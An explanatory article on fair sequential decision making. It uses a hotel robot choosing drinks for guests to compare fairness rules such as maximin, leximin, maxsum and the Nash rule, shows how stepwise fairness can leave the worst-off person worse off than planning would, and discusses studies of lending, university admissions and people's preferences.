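# How a robot that plans ahead should treat people fairly

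## A robot, several people and a rule of fairness

Fair sequential decision making is the problem of choosing a series of actions on behalf of several people when each action benefits some of them more than others. A robot that cooks for a family every evening faces this problem, and so does a school that plans a year of outings. Philosophers and welfare economists have proposed several rules for sharing benefits fairly, and these rules often lead to different actions. If the robot applies a rule such as "help the worst-off person most" to each action separately, the worst-off person can end up with less than if the robot had planned the whole series together. Moral philosophers, welfare economists, psychologists and computer scientists who study planning have all worked on the problem.

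### One drink for two guests

Gates, Griffiths and Dragan (2020), in *How to Be Helpful to Multiple People at Once*, reduced the problem to a small case. A robot that manages a hotel must choose one of four drinks to serve to two guests, A and B, who share a room. Each guest has rated every drink for the robot, with higher numbers meaning more enjoyment. Both guests get the same drink, so unlike when dividing a cake, giving A a drink he loves does not leave less for B, who may love it too. Gates and colleagues built the case for experiments on what people want such a robot to do, but it is just as useful for seeing how different rules can lead to different choices.

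The guests' numbers are utilities, where uᵢ(o) measures how good option o is for person i. In one example Gates and colleagues used, the second cup gives A 5 and B 8, the third gives A 4 and B 11, and the fourth gives A 12 and B 2. The first cup has a total of 7 and a minimum of 3, so one guest gets 3 and the other 4. It doesn't matter which guest gets which, because every rule below treats the two alike.

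Maxsum, the classical utilitarian rule, picks the option with the largest total, Σᵢ uᵢ(o). Here that is the third cup, whose total is 15.

Maximin picks the option whose worst-off person does best, which is the option with the largest minᵢ uᵢ(o). The lowest utilities for the four cups are 3, 5, 4 and 2, so maximin picks the second cup. The philosopher John Rawls made the idea famous, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* points out that he applied it to "primary goods" such as basic liberties, not to enjoyment.

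Leximin is maximin with a way of breaking ties. *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 2002) defines it as a rule that sorts the utilities of each option from lowest to highest, u₍₁₎ ≤ u₍₂₎ ≤ … ≤ u₍ₙ₎, finds the first place where two lists differ, and picks the option with the higher number there. No two cups give the worst-off guest the same utility, so leximin also picks the second cup. If the hotel added a fifth cup that gave A 5 and B 12, maximin would rank it level with the second, since the lowest utility is 5 in both. Leximin would pick the fifth, which is better because B gains and A loses nothing.

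Inequality aversion is a preference for equal shares. Economists measure it in several ways. Gates and colleagues divide each person's utility by the total and multiply the results, Πᵢ [uᵢ(o) / Σⱼ uⱼ(o)]. With two guests, the score peaks at 0.25 when both get the same utility. The first cup scores highest because the guests' shares are 3/7 and 4/7, which multiply to about 0.245.

The Nash rule, named after the mathematician John Nash, multiplies people's utilities and picks the option with the largest product, Πᵢ uᵢ(o). Strictly, it multiplies each person's gain over a fixed starting point, uᵢ(o) − uᵢ(o₀), and it doesn't rank options that leave anyone at or below that point. If the starting point is "no drink" and this is worth 0 to each guest, the products are 12, 40, 44 and 24, so the rule picks the third cup.

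| Cup | Utilities | Lowest (maximin) | Total (maxsum) | Product of shares (inequality aversion) | Product (Nash) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 and 4 | 3 | 7 | **0.245** | 12 |
| Second | 5 and 8 | **5** | 13 | 0.237 | 40 |
| Third | 4 and 11 | 4 | **15** | 0.196 | **44** |
| Fourth | 12 and 2 | 2 | 14 | 0.122 | 24 |

The robot would choose the fourth cup only under maximax, a rule that Gates and colleagues included for comparison. Maximax picks the option with the highest single utility, maxᵢ uᵢ(o), which here is A's 12. It looks like a poor fairness rule, though over repeated choices the robot might give each guest his favourite in turn.

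### What the disagreement is about

The first cup should look odd, because it gives each guest less than the second cup does and its only merit is that the guests' utilities are closer together. d'Aspremont and Gevers mention extreme egalitarian principles of this kind, which can justify lowering someone's utility when nobody benefits. Maximin and leximin never favour such a cut. The objection to them is that they put the smallest gain for the worst-off person ahead of very large losses for everyone else. Moving from the third cup to the second raises the lowest utility by 1 and lowers B's by 3. Maximin would favour the same move even if B lost 300.

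Maxsum has the opposite weakness. If one unit moves from the better-off guest to the worse-off guest, the total doesn't change, so maxsum ranks the two outcomes equal. Siddique, Li and Cao (2026), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, use such transfers in one of their three tests of a fair rule. An outcome that is better for everyone must rank higher (efficiency). A transfer from a better-off to a worse-off person, small enough not to reverse their positions, must count as an improvement (equity). Swapping people's names must not change how an outcome ranks (impartiality). Maxsum fails the equity test, and inequality aversion fails the efficiency test, as the first cup shows. Leximin passes all three, and so does the Nash product as long as everyone's utility is positive.

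A continuous range of compromises lies between maximin and maxsum. The generalized Gini function, which Siddique and colleagues use, sorts the utilities from lowest to highest and takes a weighted sum, with the largest weight on the worst-off person. With two guests and a weight w on the worse-off one, the second cup scores 5w + 8(1 − w) and the third scores 4w + 11(1 − w). The scores are equal at w = 0.75, so the robot serves the second cup if w is above 0.75 and the third if w is between 0.5 and 0.75.

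Another family, which economists call α-fair, has a single setting, α, that controls how strongly the rule favours people with little. Its formula is Σᵢ uᵢ^(1−α) / (1 − α), with Σᵢ log uᵢ in its place when α = 1. *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (2026) notes that α = 0 gives the utilitarian ranking, α = 1 gives the Nash ranking, and the ranking approaches maximin as α grows. For the hotel's cups, the choice changes from the third to the second when α is a little below 1.5. Part of the disagreement over fairness rules is therefore about which value of α to use, and values between the two extremes are also possible.

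### Two rules called maximin

Decision theory has a second rule with the same name. The statistician Abraham Wald proposed it around 1940 for choices whose results depend on facts the chooser does not know. The chooser finds the worst result each act could have in any possible state of the world, then picks the act whose worst result is least bad. Wald's rule compares results across states of the world, while the fairness rule compares them across people.

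Suppose the robot can serve tea, which gives A 2 and B 9 whatever happens, or coffee from a machine that may be faulty.

| Drink | Machine works | Machine is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Tea | A 2, B 9 | A 2, B 9 |
| Coffee | A 6, B 6 | A 4, B 4 |

Under maximin across people, the robot should choose coffee whatever the state of the machine, because the worst-off guest gets 6 or 4 from coffee and only 2 from tea. To apply Wald's rule, the robot needs a measure of how good a whole result is. If it uses the total, it should choose tea, because the total for tea is certain to be 11, while the total for coffee could fall to 8.

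The two rules can also differ when only one guest is in the room. Lemonade gives him 4 for certain, and a cocktail gives him 10 or 1 with equal chances. Under Wald's rule, the robot serves the lemonade. Maximin across people doesn't settle the choice, because the only guest is automatically the worst off and the rule doesn't specify how much risk to take on his behalf. If the robot goes by his average prospects, it serves the cocktail, which averages 5.5.

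Much of the confusion comes from Rawls, whose theory of justice contains both ideas. His principle that inequalities should work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged is a maximin across people. According to the encyclopedia entry *Maximin Principle*, Rawls rejected that name for it because readers would confuse it with the rule about uncertainty. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) called them "two very different things" and gave reasons for the principle that do not depend on the rule about uncertainty. He also did not accept Wald's rule as a general guide to uncertain choices, as *The Difference Principle Would Not Be Chosen behind the Veil of Ignorance* notes. The distinction matters for a robot that plans because its plans can affect several people and turn out in several ways. An engineer can make it cautious about one of these without making it cautious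 about the other. Below, "maximin" on its own means the rule across people.

### From one drink to many

Guests usually stay for more than one drink. Over several evenings each guest collects a series of utilities, and the sum of the series is his total. The number of steps over which the robot plans, or over which somebody judges it, is the horizon. The floor is the total of whoever is worst off when the sequence ends:

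floor = minᵢ (uᵢ,₁ + uᵢ,₂ + … + uᵢ,ₕ), where h is the horizon.

If A gets 6, 1 and 4 over three evenings and B gets 3, 5 and 2, the totals are 11 and 10, and the floor is 10. B is the worst-off guest overall, even though A had the worst single evening. The same four cups are more interesting when the robot serves them repeatedly because the guest with the worst evening may not be the one with the worst total.

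Today's drink can also change what is possible tomorrow. Serving the last of the lemons tonight rules out lemonade until the next delivery, and the delivery may be late. The standard model for such problems is the Markov decision process, which Nashed, Svegliato and Blodgett (2023), in *Fairness and Sequential Decision Making*, describe by four parts:

- a set of states, S: the situations that can arise, such as what the hotel has in stock and who is in the room;
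- a set of actions, A: the drinks the robot can serve;
- a transition function, T(s, a, s′): the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- a reward function, R(s, a): the immediate benefit of taking action a in state s.

At each step the robot acts, collects the reward and moves to a new state. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the chances of what comes next depend only on the present state and action. For example, if the hotel has two lemons left, what the robot can do with them doesn't depend on how the hotel came to have two.

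In the ordinary model, the reward is one number. With several people, it becomes a list with one entry per person, r(s, a) = (r₁, r₂, …, rₙ). In the hotel example, each entry is one guest's enjoyment of the drink. Researchers call a model with this kind of reward a multi-objective Markov decision process.

A policy, written π, specifies what the robot does in every situation it may reach. Unlike a list of drinks for the week, it also covers evenings when the delivery fails. A policy may fix one action for each state or give probabilities for several. Siddique and colleagues distinguish stationary policies, which depend only on the present state, from policies that also use the history. This difference matters for fairness. If the state includes only the stock of drinks, a stationary policy cannot make up to B for a bad drink last night, because the state doesn't include what he was served.

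Each policy gives person i an expected total,

Vᵢ(π) = E[rᵢ,₁ + γrᵢ,₂ + γ²rᵢ,₃ + …],

where E is the average over everything that chance may bring and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. For a finite horizon planners commonly set γ = 1, so that a drink on Friday counts as much as one on Monday. An endless sequence needs γ below 1 to keep the totals finite.

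With a single reward, the best policy is the one with the highest value. With several people, there is often no single best policy, because one policy is better for A and another is better for B. The model doesn't determine which to choose, so we need a fairness rule. *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applies the rules to each person's value Vᵢ(π), which is already an average over chance. Maximin picks the policy π with the largest minᵢ Vᵢ(π), and the Nash rule picks the π with the largest product of the Vᵢ(π). *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Tian and Peng, 2022) instead computes the welfare of the totals that people end up with, and then averages over chance. The two methods give the same result if nothing is left to chance.

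### What the numbers have to mean

All of this depends on two assumptions about utility. One is that utilities are comparable between people, so that A's 5 means less enjoyment than B's 8. Suppose A had reported his enjoyment on a scale three times as wide. The utilities for A and B would then be 15 and 8 for the second cup, 12 and 11 for the third, and 36 and 2 for the fourth. Maximin would switch from the second cup to the third, and maxsum from the third to the fourth, even though neither guest's feelings about any drink had changed. The Nash product would still favor the third cup, because tripling A's numbers triples every product, but it does require a fixed zero for each guest.

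The rules need different kinds of comparison between people. Maximin and leximin compare levels (is A worse off than B?), while maxsum compares differences (does A gain more than B loses?). If people's utilities can't be compared at all, the economist Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem applies. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states it for welfare, once there are three or more options, no method can meet all of these conditions: it handles every possible set of individual utilities, it produces a complete and consistent ranking, it follows unanimous preferences, it ranks any two options by people's utilities for those two alone, and it lets no single person dictate the result. The problem is more serious when utility measures private feelings, which are hard to compare, than when it measures resources, which are much easier to compare. A hotel robot that relies on reported enjoyment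 faces the harder case.

The other assumption is that each person's utilities add up over time. This requires more information about utilities than maximin needs in a single choice, where only their order matters. Squaring every utility on both guests' scales keeps that order, so maximin picks the same cup, but it can change which guest has the lower total. Suppose one guest gets 5 and 5 over two evenings, and the other gets 2 and 7. Their totals are 10 and 9, so the second guest is worse off. After squaring, the totals are 50 and 53, so the first guest is worse off. The floor is therefore meaningful only if the size of the gap between two utilities is meaningful.

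Adding up a person's rewards also lets a good evening fully make up for a bad one. Some problems with adding are easy to fix. If A tires of lemonade by the third glass, the state can include how many glasses he has had, and the reward for the next one can be lower. But if a pleasant Tuesday can't make up for a miserable Monday, adding more information to the state won't help, because the robot shouldn't be comparing totals.

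## Why the fairest choice at each step can leave someone worse off

Suppose the two guests stay for several evenings, and the robot can serve any of the four cups each time. Suppose also that a good evening makes up for a bad one, so each guest's total is what matters. Serving the fairest cup every evening, the obvious way to treat the guests fairly, can leave the worse-off guest with a lower total than another plan would, and there is no limit to how large the shortfall can be.

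### Three ways to apply maximin

A robot can apply maximin to tonight's drink, to the totals so far or to the whole stay.

- Under the stepwise rule, the robot looks only at tonight's utilities. It picks the option o with the largest minᵢ uᵢ(o), whatever the guests had before and whatever they may get later.
- Under the running-total rule, the robot adds tonight's utilities to what each guest already has. If Uᵢ is guest i's total so far, it picks the o with the largest minᵢ [Uᵢ + uᵢ(o)]. The past counts and the future doesn't.
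- Under the look-ahead rule, the robot applies maximin once, to the whole sequence. It picks the o₁, o₂, …, oₕ with the largest minᵢ [uᵢ(o₁) + uᵢ(o₂) + … + uᵢ(oₕ)].

When two options tie under any of these rules, the robot uses leximin to choose between them.

Start with a stay of two evenings. The order of the drinks doesn't affect the totals, so there are ten possible pairs of cups, as Gates and colleagues count them. The four pairs that include the first cup all have floors of 9 or less. The other six are:

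| Cups served | A's total | B's total | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second and second | 10 | 16 | 10 |
| Second and third | 9 | 19 | 9 |
| Second and fourth | 17 | 10 | 10 |
| Third and third | 8 | 22 | 8 |
| Third and fourth | 16 | 13 | **13** |
| Fourth and fourth | 24 | 4 | 4 |

Under the stepwise rule, the robot serves the second cup (5 for A, 8 for B) on both evenings, and A, the worse-off guest, ends with 10. Under the look-ahead rule, it serves the third cup (4 for A, 11 for B) on one evening and the fourth (12 for A, 2 for B) on the other, and the worse-off guest, now B, ends with 13. Each guest has one poor evening and one very good one. Only maximax would select the fourth cup for a single evening, but the best plan for two evenings includes it.

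The running-total rule does no better than the stepwise rule here. On the first evening nobody has anything yet, so the robot serves the second cup and the totals are 5 and 8. On the second evening it can bring the totals to 10 and 16 with the second cup, 9 and 19 with the third, or 17 and 10 with the fourth. The second and fourth cups tie at a minimum of 10, and leximin favours the fourth because 17 is more than 16. To reach a minimum of 13, the robot would have had to serve the third or fourth cup on the first evening, when either would have looked less fair than the second.

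On the third evening, the robot can serve the third cup and bring the totals from 17 and 10 to 21 and 21. That floor of 21 is the highest among the 20 possible combinations of three cups. The running-total rule now matches the look-ahead rule, while the stepwise rule has reached only 15. This result depends on how the robot broke the tie on the second evening. If it had served the second cup again, the best it could do on the third evening would be 22 and 18.

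The stepwise rule also wastes utility. After three evenings it leaves A with 15 and B with 24. If the robot had served the third cup twice and the fourth once, A would have had 20 and B would still have had 24. The robot never wastes utility this way if it applies maximin to totals and breaks ties with leximin, but it can if it applies maximin evening by evening.

Over longer stays the three rules drift apart:

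| Evenings | Stepwise floor | Running-total floor | Look-ahead floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 13 |
| 3 | 15 | 21 | 21 |
| 4 | 20 | 26 | 26 |
| 5 | 25 | 31 | 36 |
| 6 | 30 | 42 | 42 |
| 17 | 85 | 115 | 124 |

Under the running-total rule, the robot repeats a cycle of second, fourth and third cup. The guests' totals are equal after every cycle, so the robot faces the same choice again, and each guest gets an average of 7 an evening. That is much better than the 5 an evening A gets under the stepwise rule, but a robot that plans 17 evenings can do better by serving the third cup ten times and the fourth cup seven times. Both guests then end with 124, or about 7.3 an evening.

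We can check that 124 is the limit without listing every combination. We score each cup by adding 9 times A's utility to 8 times B's. The third and fourth cups both score 124, the second scores 109, and the first scores at most 60, so the total score over 17 evenings can't exceed 17 × 124. If both guests had more than 124, the total score would be more than (9 + 8) × 124, which is that same maximum, so at least one guest must have 124 or less.

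### Why the totals come apart

The cause is a simple inequality. Let mₜ be the utility of whoever is worst off on evening t. Nobody gets less than mₜ on that evening, so uᵢ,ₜ ≥ mₜ for every guest i. Adding up the evenings gives

uᵢ,₁ + uᵢ,₂ + … + uᵢ,ₕ ≥ m₁ + m₂ + … + mₕ.

This holds for every guest, so it holds for the guest with the lowest total:

minᵢ Σₜ uᵢ,ₜ ≥ Σₜ minᵢ uᵢ,ₜ.

The floor, which is the total utility of the person who ends up worst off, is never below the sum of the lowest utilities at each step. Under the stepwise rule, the robot makes the lowest utility at each step as large as possible. This guarantees a certain floor, but a different plan may have a smaller sum and a higher floor.

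In the cup example, if the robot serves the second cup twice, the minimums are 5 and 5, and both sides equal 10. If it serves the third and fourth cups, the minimums are 4 and 2, so the right side is only 6 while the floor is 13. No guest ends up with 6, because that sum combines A's bad evening with B's.

The two sides are equal exactly when the same person is worst off, or tied for worst off, at every step. If A's total equals the sum of the minimums, A got exactly the minimum every evening, because A could never get less than the minimum on one evening to offset getting more on another.

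The stepwise rule sometimes does as well as planning. Suppose the options on each evening don't depend on what the robot served before, and the best plan has A worst off every evening. That plan's floor then equals its sum of minimums. The stepwise rule's sum of minimums is at least as large, because the rule maximises each minimum separately, and its floor can't be lower than that sum. Its floor therefore equals the best plan's. For example, A is always worst off if A likes every drink less than B does, and the robot can then serve A's favourite every evening without planning. Planning can raise the floor only when the robot can spread the bad evenings among different people, as it can with guests whose tastes conflict.

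The condition isn't necessary. If the cups were (5,5), (9,1) and (1,9), the guests would reach 10 and 10 after two evenings whether the robot alternated between the last two cups or served (5,5) twice. The worst-off guest changes when the robot alternates, but alternating has no advantage.

There is no upper limit to the gap. With the original cups, the look-ahead floor rises by about 2.3 more per evening than the stepwise floor, so the gap exceeds any number if the guests stay long enough. The gap can also be very large after only two evenings. Suppose the options are (1,1), (K,0) and (0,K), where K is any number above 2. Under the stepwise rule, the robot serves (1,1) twice, for a floor of 2. If it served (K,0) and then (0,K), the floor would be K, so with K = 1,000 the stepwise rule leaves the worst-off guest with 2 instead of 1,000.

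Keeping a running total doesn't help here. After (1,1) on the first evening, the robot can reach totals of (2,2), (K + 1, 1) or (1, K + 1), and it chooses (2,2) because its minimum is highest. The running-total rule worked well with the original cups because the second cup was unequal, which created an imbalance for the robot to correct. Here (1,1) creates no imbalance, so the robot chooses it every evening.

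Maxsum has no such gap when the options are fixed. The total over everyone and every evening is the same whether we add up the guests first or the evenings first:

Σᵢ Σₜ uᵢ,ₜ = Σₜ Σᵢ uᵢ,ₜ.

A robot that maximises the total each evening therefore maximises the total for the stay. It serves the third cup every time and reaches 30 after two evenings, more than any other pair gives. But the Nash rule has the same problem as maximin. For a single evening, the third cup has the largest product, 44, and serving it twice gives the guests totals of 8 and 22, with a product of 176. Serving the third and fourth cups instead gives totals of 16 and 13, with a product of 208. Under both maximin and the Nash rule, how much an extra unit matters depends on how much each guest already has, and a robot that considers each evening in isolation ignores this.

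### When today's choice changes tomorrow's options

So far the same cups have been available every evening. Now suppose the robot chooses between two drinks on Monday, and its choice determines what it can serve on Tuesday.

| Monday's choice | Monday (A, B) | Tuesday (A, B) | Totals | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 3, 3 | 0, 6 | 3, 9 | 3 |
| R | 2, 2 | 5, 5 | 7, 7 | 7 |

L might be a fresh fruit punch that uses up all the fruit, so only a bitter aperitif is left on Tuesday. B enjoys it, but A can't drink it. R might be bottled juice, which is duller but saves the fruit for Tuesday, when the weather is hot and both guests enjoy the punch more.

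On Monday L gives both guests more than R does, so the robot picks L under the stepwise rule. It also picks L under the running-total rule, since there are no earlier evenings to count. On Tuesday it has no choice left, and A finishes with 3. A robot that looked ahead would pick R, and both guests would finish with 7.

The stepwise robot loses out here because it never gets the chance to serve (5,5), which is a different cause from the one in the original cups example. In the R plan the guests are tied every evening, so the floor of 7 equals the sum of the minimums, 2 + 5. With fixed options, that would mean there was no gap. Maxsum can fail in this way too. L has the larger total on Monday, 6 against 4, but the two-day totals are 12 for L and 14 for R. Nashed and colleagues call a system "myopic" if it considers decisions independently and one at a time, and a myopic robot can go wrong in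 this way whatever rule it follows. Under maximin both causes can operate together, which makes planning harder, and methods for computing a fair plan have to account for this.

Rationing is a common case. Suppose the hotel has nine lemons and three guests, A, B and C, who arrive on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday and leave the same day. Each guest gets one unit of utility per lemon's worth of lemonade, up to six lemons. If the robot considers only the guest who is present, that guest is the worst off by default, so the robot gives A six lemons and B the remaining three. C gets nothing, and the floor is 0. If the robot plans for all three guests, each gets three lemons and the floor is 3.

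Even if the robot includes the absent guests, it also has to count how they could benefit from the lemons later in the week, which running totals leave out. Suppose it keeps running totals for all three guests from Monday onwards. B and C are at 0 on Monday whatever A gets, so the minimum is 0 for every choice, and maximin doesn't settle how many lemons A should have. Leximin then compares the next-lowest total, which is also 0, and finally A's, so it favours giving A all six.

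The right amount to save also depends on what later guests will want. If B wants only one lemon, the robot should give A four, B one and C four. Serving each guest on request would give them six, one and two. Maximin ranks the two outcomes equally because B gets one lemon in both, but leximin ranks the first higher because the guest with the next fewest gets four instead of two. A robot that didn't know B would want only one lemon would have saved too many on Monday.

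Rationing can also work the other way round, with the people present from the start and the goods arriving over time. Gates and colleagues describe research on a food distribution problem in which one decision maker repeatedly allocates food to charities. Nashed and colleagues give the example of a power plant that can supply only so many kilowatts. If demand goes above that level, the plant may have to cut off whole neighbourhoods. It can also raise the price of power, which affects how much people want later. A planner can therefore act before the shortage and may not have to cut off any neighbourhood, whereas a controller that waits for the shortage and then picks the least unfair cut misses that chance.

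### Loans that lower the borrower's score

In the hotel, an early choice uses up something in the kitchen, while in lending it affects how easily the borrower can get another loan. People who repay find it easier to borrow again, and people who default find it harder. So a rule that shares out loans fairly today may leave some people with worse prospects.

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, worked this out for a bank that lends to two groups, one of them disadvantaged. Every applicant has a credit score x, and ρ(x) is the probability that someone with that score repays. The bank's expected profit on a loan is

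u(x) = u₊ρ(x) + u₋(1 − ρ(x)),

where u₊ is the gain if the borrower repays and u₋ the loss if he defaults. The expected change in the borrower's score has the same form:

Δ(x) = c₊ρ(x) + c₋(1 − ρ(x)).

A group's average score then changes by Δμ = Σₓ π(x) τ(x) Δ(x), where π(x) is the share of the group with score x and τ(x) is the probability that a person with that score gets a loan. People without a loan keep the same score.

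An invented example shows what follows. Let repayment add 50 points to a score and default subtract 100. The disadvantaged group has 100 members:

| Members | Chance of repaying | Expected change in score from a loan |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.9 | +35 |
| 30 | 0.7 | +5 |
| 40 | 0.4 | −40 |

If the bank lends to the 30 most reliable people, the group's average score rises by 10.5 points. If it lends to 60, the average rises by 12. Each loan beyond 60 reduces this gain, which reaches zero at 90 loans and becomes a 4-point loss at 100. Liu and colleagues call the graph of the change in average score against the number of loans the outcome curve. They proved that the curve rises to a peak and then falls if a loan does more good to people with higher scores.

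A bank that cares only about profit stops lending before further loans would lower the group's average score. Suppose it gains 1 on a loan that is repaid and loses 4 on a default. It breaks even when the chance of repayment is 0.8, whereas the borrower's score breaks even at about 0.67, so the bank lends only to the first 30. Liu and colleagues proved in general that profit-seeking can't lower a group's average score if every loan that is profitable for the bank also raises the borrower's expected score. They consider this assumption reasonable because a bank risks the whole sum it lends but can gain only the interest.

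A fairness rule called demographic parity would require the bank to lend to the same share of both groups. If the other group is much larger and mostly reliable, the bank will choose a rate that suits that group. If that rate is 95 percent, the bank must lend to 35 of the 40 members of the disadvantaged group who will probably default, and the group's average score falls by 2 points. Liu and colleagues proved that demographic parity can do this kind of harm when the disadvantaged group is a small enough part of the population and would lose out at the bank's most profitable lending rate for the other group.

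Equal opportunity is a narrower requirement that the bank lend to the same share of people who would repay in each group. It can also lead to too many loans or too few. A profit-seeking bank may lend to a smaller share of the disadvantaged group than of the other group, but to a larger share of that group's reliable borrowers. To make the shares of reliable borrowers equal, the bank may then cut its lending to the disadvantaged group.

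Liu and colleagues found that either rule can raise, lower or leave unchanged the group's average, depending on the circumstances, so none of this means that fairness rules usually backfire. In the example, any lending rate between 30 and about 64 percent is better for the group than the rate the profit-seeking bank would choose. Fairness rules also look better if the bank underestimates the group's ability to repay, because it then lends too little to start with. Liu and colleagues' experiments on a sample of 301,536 credit scores collected in 2003 agreed with their theory.

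They also proposed a more direct approach, in which the bank chooses the loans that raise the disadvantaged group's average score the most while keeping its loss of profit below a set limit. In the example, a bank with a generous enough limit would lend to 60 people. Like the look-ahead rule, this approach judges loans by where people end up. But it isn't maximin, because the average can rise by 12 points while each person who defaults loses 100, and those people may be the worst off. The model also covers only one round of lending, so it can't show whether the harm grows or fades over time.

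The direct approach needs a good estimate of how a loan changes a score. Weber, Metevier and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees*, designed an algorithm called ELF that learns a decision rule with a guarantee about its long-term effects. The probability that ELF returns an unfair rule is below a tolerance set by the user, such as 5 percent. According to *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024), methods of this type learn from past decisions and then estimate the delayed effects by importance sampling, which gives some recorded cases more weight so that the records resemble what a different rule would have produced.

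### What a bank gains by planning

*Fairness with Dynamics* (Wen, Bastani and Topcu, 2019) extends the lending problem to many rounds and compares a planner with methods that ignore the future. It uses a Markov decision process in which the state is the bank's estimate of one applicant's reliability. The estimate consists of two numbers, α and β, which are roughly counts of good and bad signs, and the expected chance of repayment is α / (α + β). A repaid loan adds 1 to α, and a default adds 1 to β.

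A refusal adds a number τ to β, because someone who can't get a loan may have to borrow elsewhere at a higher price and become poorer. Take an applicant with α = 6 and β = 4, whose chance of repaying is 0.6. If τ is 0.5, one refusal lowers that chance to about 0.57 and a second to about 0.55, which gives the bank more reason to refuse him a third time. Two groups that start slightly apart can move further apart through refusals alone.

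Wen and colleagues required the bank to offer loans to the white majority and to minority applicants at nearly the same average rate over the whole sequence, with later offers counting for less. They allowed a gap of 0.1, or ten percentage points. The simulation compared four methods:

- The race-blind method has no fairness requirement and ignores the applicant's race.
- The optimistic method enforces equal rates as if the bank's decisions never changed the applicants.
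- The conservative method enforces equal rates for every way the applicants might change. In this model, the bank then has to offer loans with the same probability to everyone, whatever their record.
- The planner enforces equal rates for the changes that its own decisions will cause.

| Method | Bank's reward | Gap in loan offers |
|---|---|---|
| Race-blind | 10.43 | 0.42 |
| Optimistic | 10.41 | 0.14 |
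| Planner | 10.40 | 0.10 |
| Conservative | 10.00 | 0 |

The planner met the requirement while giving up about 0.3 percent of the bank's reward. The conservative method gave up about 4 percent, and the optimistic method missed the limit. Still, most of the improvement came from having a fairness requirement at all, which reduced the gap from 0.42 to 0.14, and planning reduced it by another 0.04. Planning mattered even less when Wen and colleagues used equal opportunity instead. The gap was then 0.37 for the race-blind method, 0.11 for the optimistic one and 0.10 for the planner.

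These results show that ignoring the future can break a fairness requirement, but not how often or how badly this would happen in real lending. Wen and colleagues estimated the starting distribution from credit data and chose several other settings by hand, including τ, which determines how much a refusal hurts. They say measuring such effects would require data on the same people over time. The optimistic bank was also less short-sighted than a robot under the stepwise rule, because it planned ahead for profit and ignored the future only when it checked for fairness.

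### Sacrificing a little this year

The bank gave up some reward for fairness. In *Policy Fairness and Unknown Bias Dynamics in Sequential Allocations*, Segal, George and Dimitrakakis (2023) modelled university admissions and found that a university can avoid this loss if it looks far enough ahead.

The university in the model admits 15 percent of applicants each year and tries to produce as many successful students as possible, with no fairness requirement. Applicants from the advantaged and disadvantaged groups have the same spread of ability, but social bias holds back the disadvantaged group, which makes up 30 percent of the population. An advantaged applicant's chance of success equals his ability. A disadvantaged applicant's chance is his ability multiplied by s, a bias factor between 0 and 1. If s is 1, there is no bias.

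The university's choices affect next year's s. Under one assumption, which Segal and colleagues call representation dynamics, young people do better if they see role models from their own group at university. The next bias factor is

0.7 + 0.3 × (share of the disadvantaged group admitted) / 0.15,

with a maximum of 1. Suppose s starts at 0.9. A university that wants the most successful students this year admits everyone above a single threshold, whatever their group. Alternatively, it can admit 15 percent of each group. Working through the formulas for 100,000 applicants a year gives:

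| Year | Single threshold: bias factor | Single threshold: successful students | Equal shares: bias factor | Equal shares: successful students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 13,540 | 0.90 | 13,459 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 13,479 | 1.00 | 13,875 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 13,419 | 1.00 | 13,875 |
| 4 | 0.77 | 13,393 | 1.00 | 13,875 |

With equal shares, the university has 81 fewer successful students in the first year but 396 more in the second. With a single threshold, fewer disadvantaged applicants get in each year, which leaves the next applicants with fewer role models. By the fourth year, none get in. This is the same pattern as L and R, except that the single threshold also sets back the university's own goal, as well as harming the disadvantaged group.

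Segal and colleagues looked for the best policy under many discount factors, from those that give almost all the weight to this year to those that give a lot of weight to the future. Policies that gave the future more weight were fairer but produced fewer successful students over a single step, while over 150 steps they were fairer and produced more successful students. Much of the apparent conflict between fairness and success in this model is therefore a trade-off between this year's results and those of later years.

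The advice reverses if people judge the disadvantaged group by how well its admitted students do compared with the others, an assumption Segal and colleagues call relative success dynamics. Starting from 0.9 again, a single threshold raises the bias factor to about 0.98, while equal shares raise it only to 0.97. The university can do better still by setting a higher threshold for disadvantaged applicants, as the best long-term policies did once s was high enough. Two universities that have the same goal and plan equally far ahead could therefore treat the same applicants in opposite ways because they disagree about what causes bias.

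A university that doesn't know the causes could try to learn them from each year's results. Segal and colleagues simulated this for 500 steps, with a low discount factor. Methods that averaged over several plausible guesses about the causes usually did best. But the best method for producing successful students wasn't always the best for reducing bias, so a university would have to check both.

Segal and colleagues accept that a higher threshold for disadvantaged applicants may be unfair whatever its long-term effects. They also judge a policy by more than the state it reaches. Two universities might both have eliminated bias after 20 years, though one discriminated in every year except the last and the other only in the first. Anyone who looks only at year 20 will rate them the same. Fazelpour, Lipton and Danks, in *Algorithmic Fairness and the Situated Dynamics of Justice*, draw on moral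 philosophy to argue similarly that we should judge the whole path a society takes, because a description of the ideal end state leaves out what happens to people on the way there.

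## What people say the robot should do

Planning raised the worst-off guest's total in the hotel example, but people might still prefer that each drink be fair, even if the totals are worse. Gates and colleagues ran three online experiments to test whether people want a robot to plan. In the first, participants chose one drink for two guests. In the second, they chose two or three drinks in a row. In the third, they chose between the combined results of several drinks.

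### Choosing one drink

Each participant saw 20 tables showing how much two guests would enjoy each of four drinks. In four tables, maximin, maxsum, maximax and inequality aversion each favoured a different drink, as in the hotel example. In another four, every drink had the same total utility, and in four more, every drink gave the worse-off guest the same utility. The other eight were random. All the utilities were positive and no drink had a total above 16, so participants needed only simple addition.

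Gates and colleagues recruited people with US internet addresses through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each person read one of five versions of the story:

- Human manager: the participant manages the hotel and picks a drink for the guests.
- Robot: a robot manages the hotel, and the participant picks the drink it should serve.
- Robot, friends: the robot's guests are friends with each other.
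- Robot, strangers: the robot's guests don't know each other.
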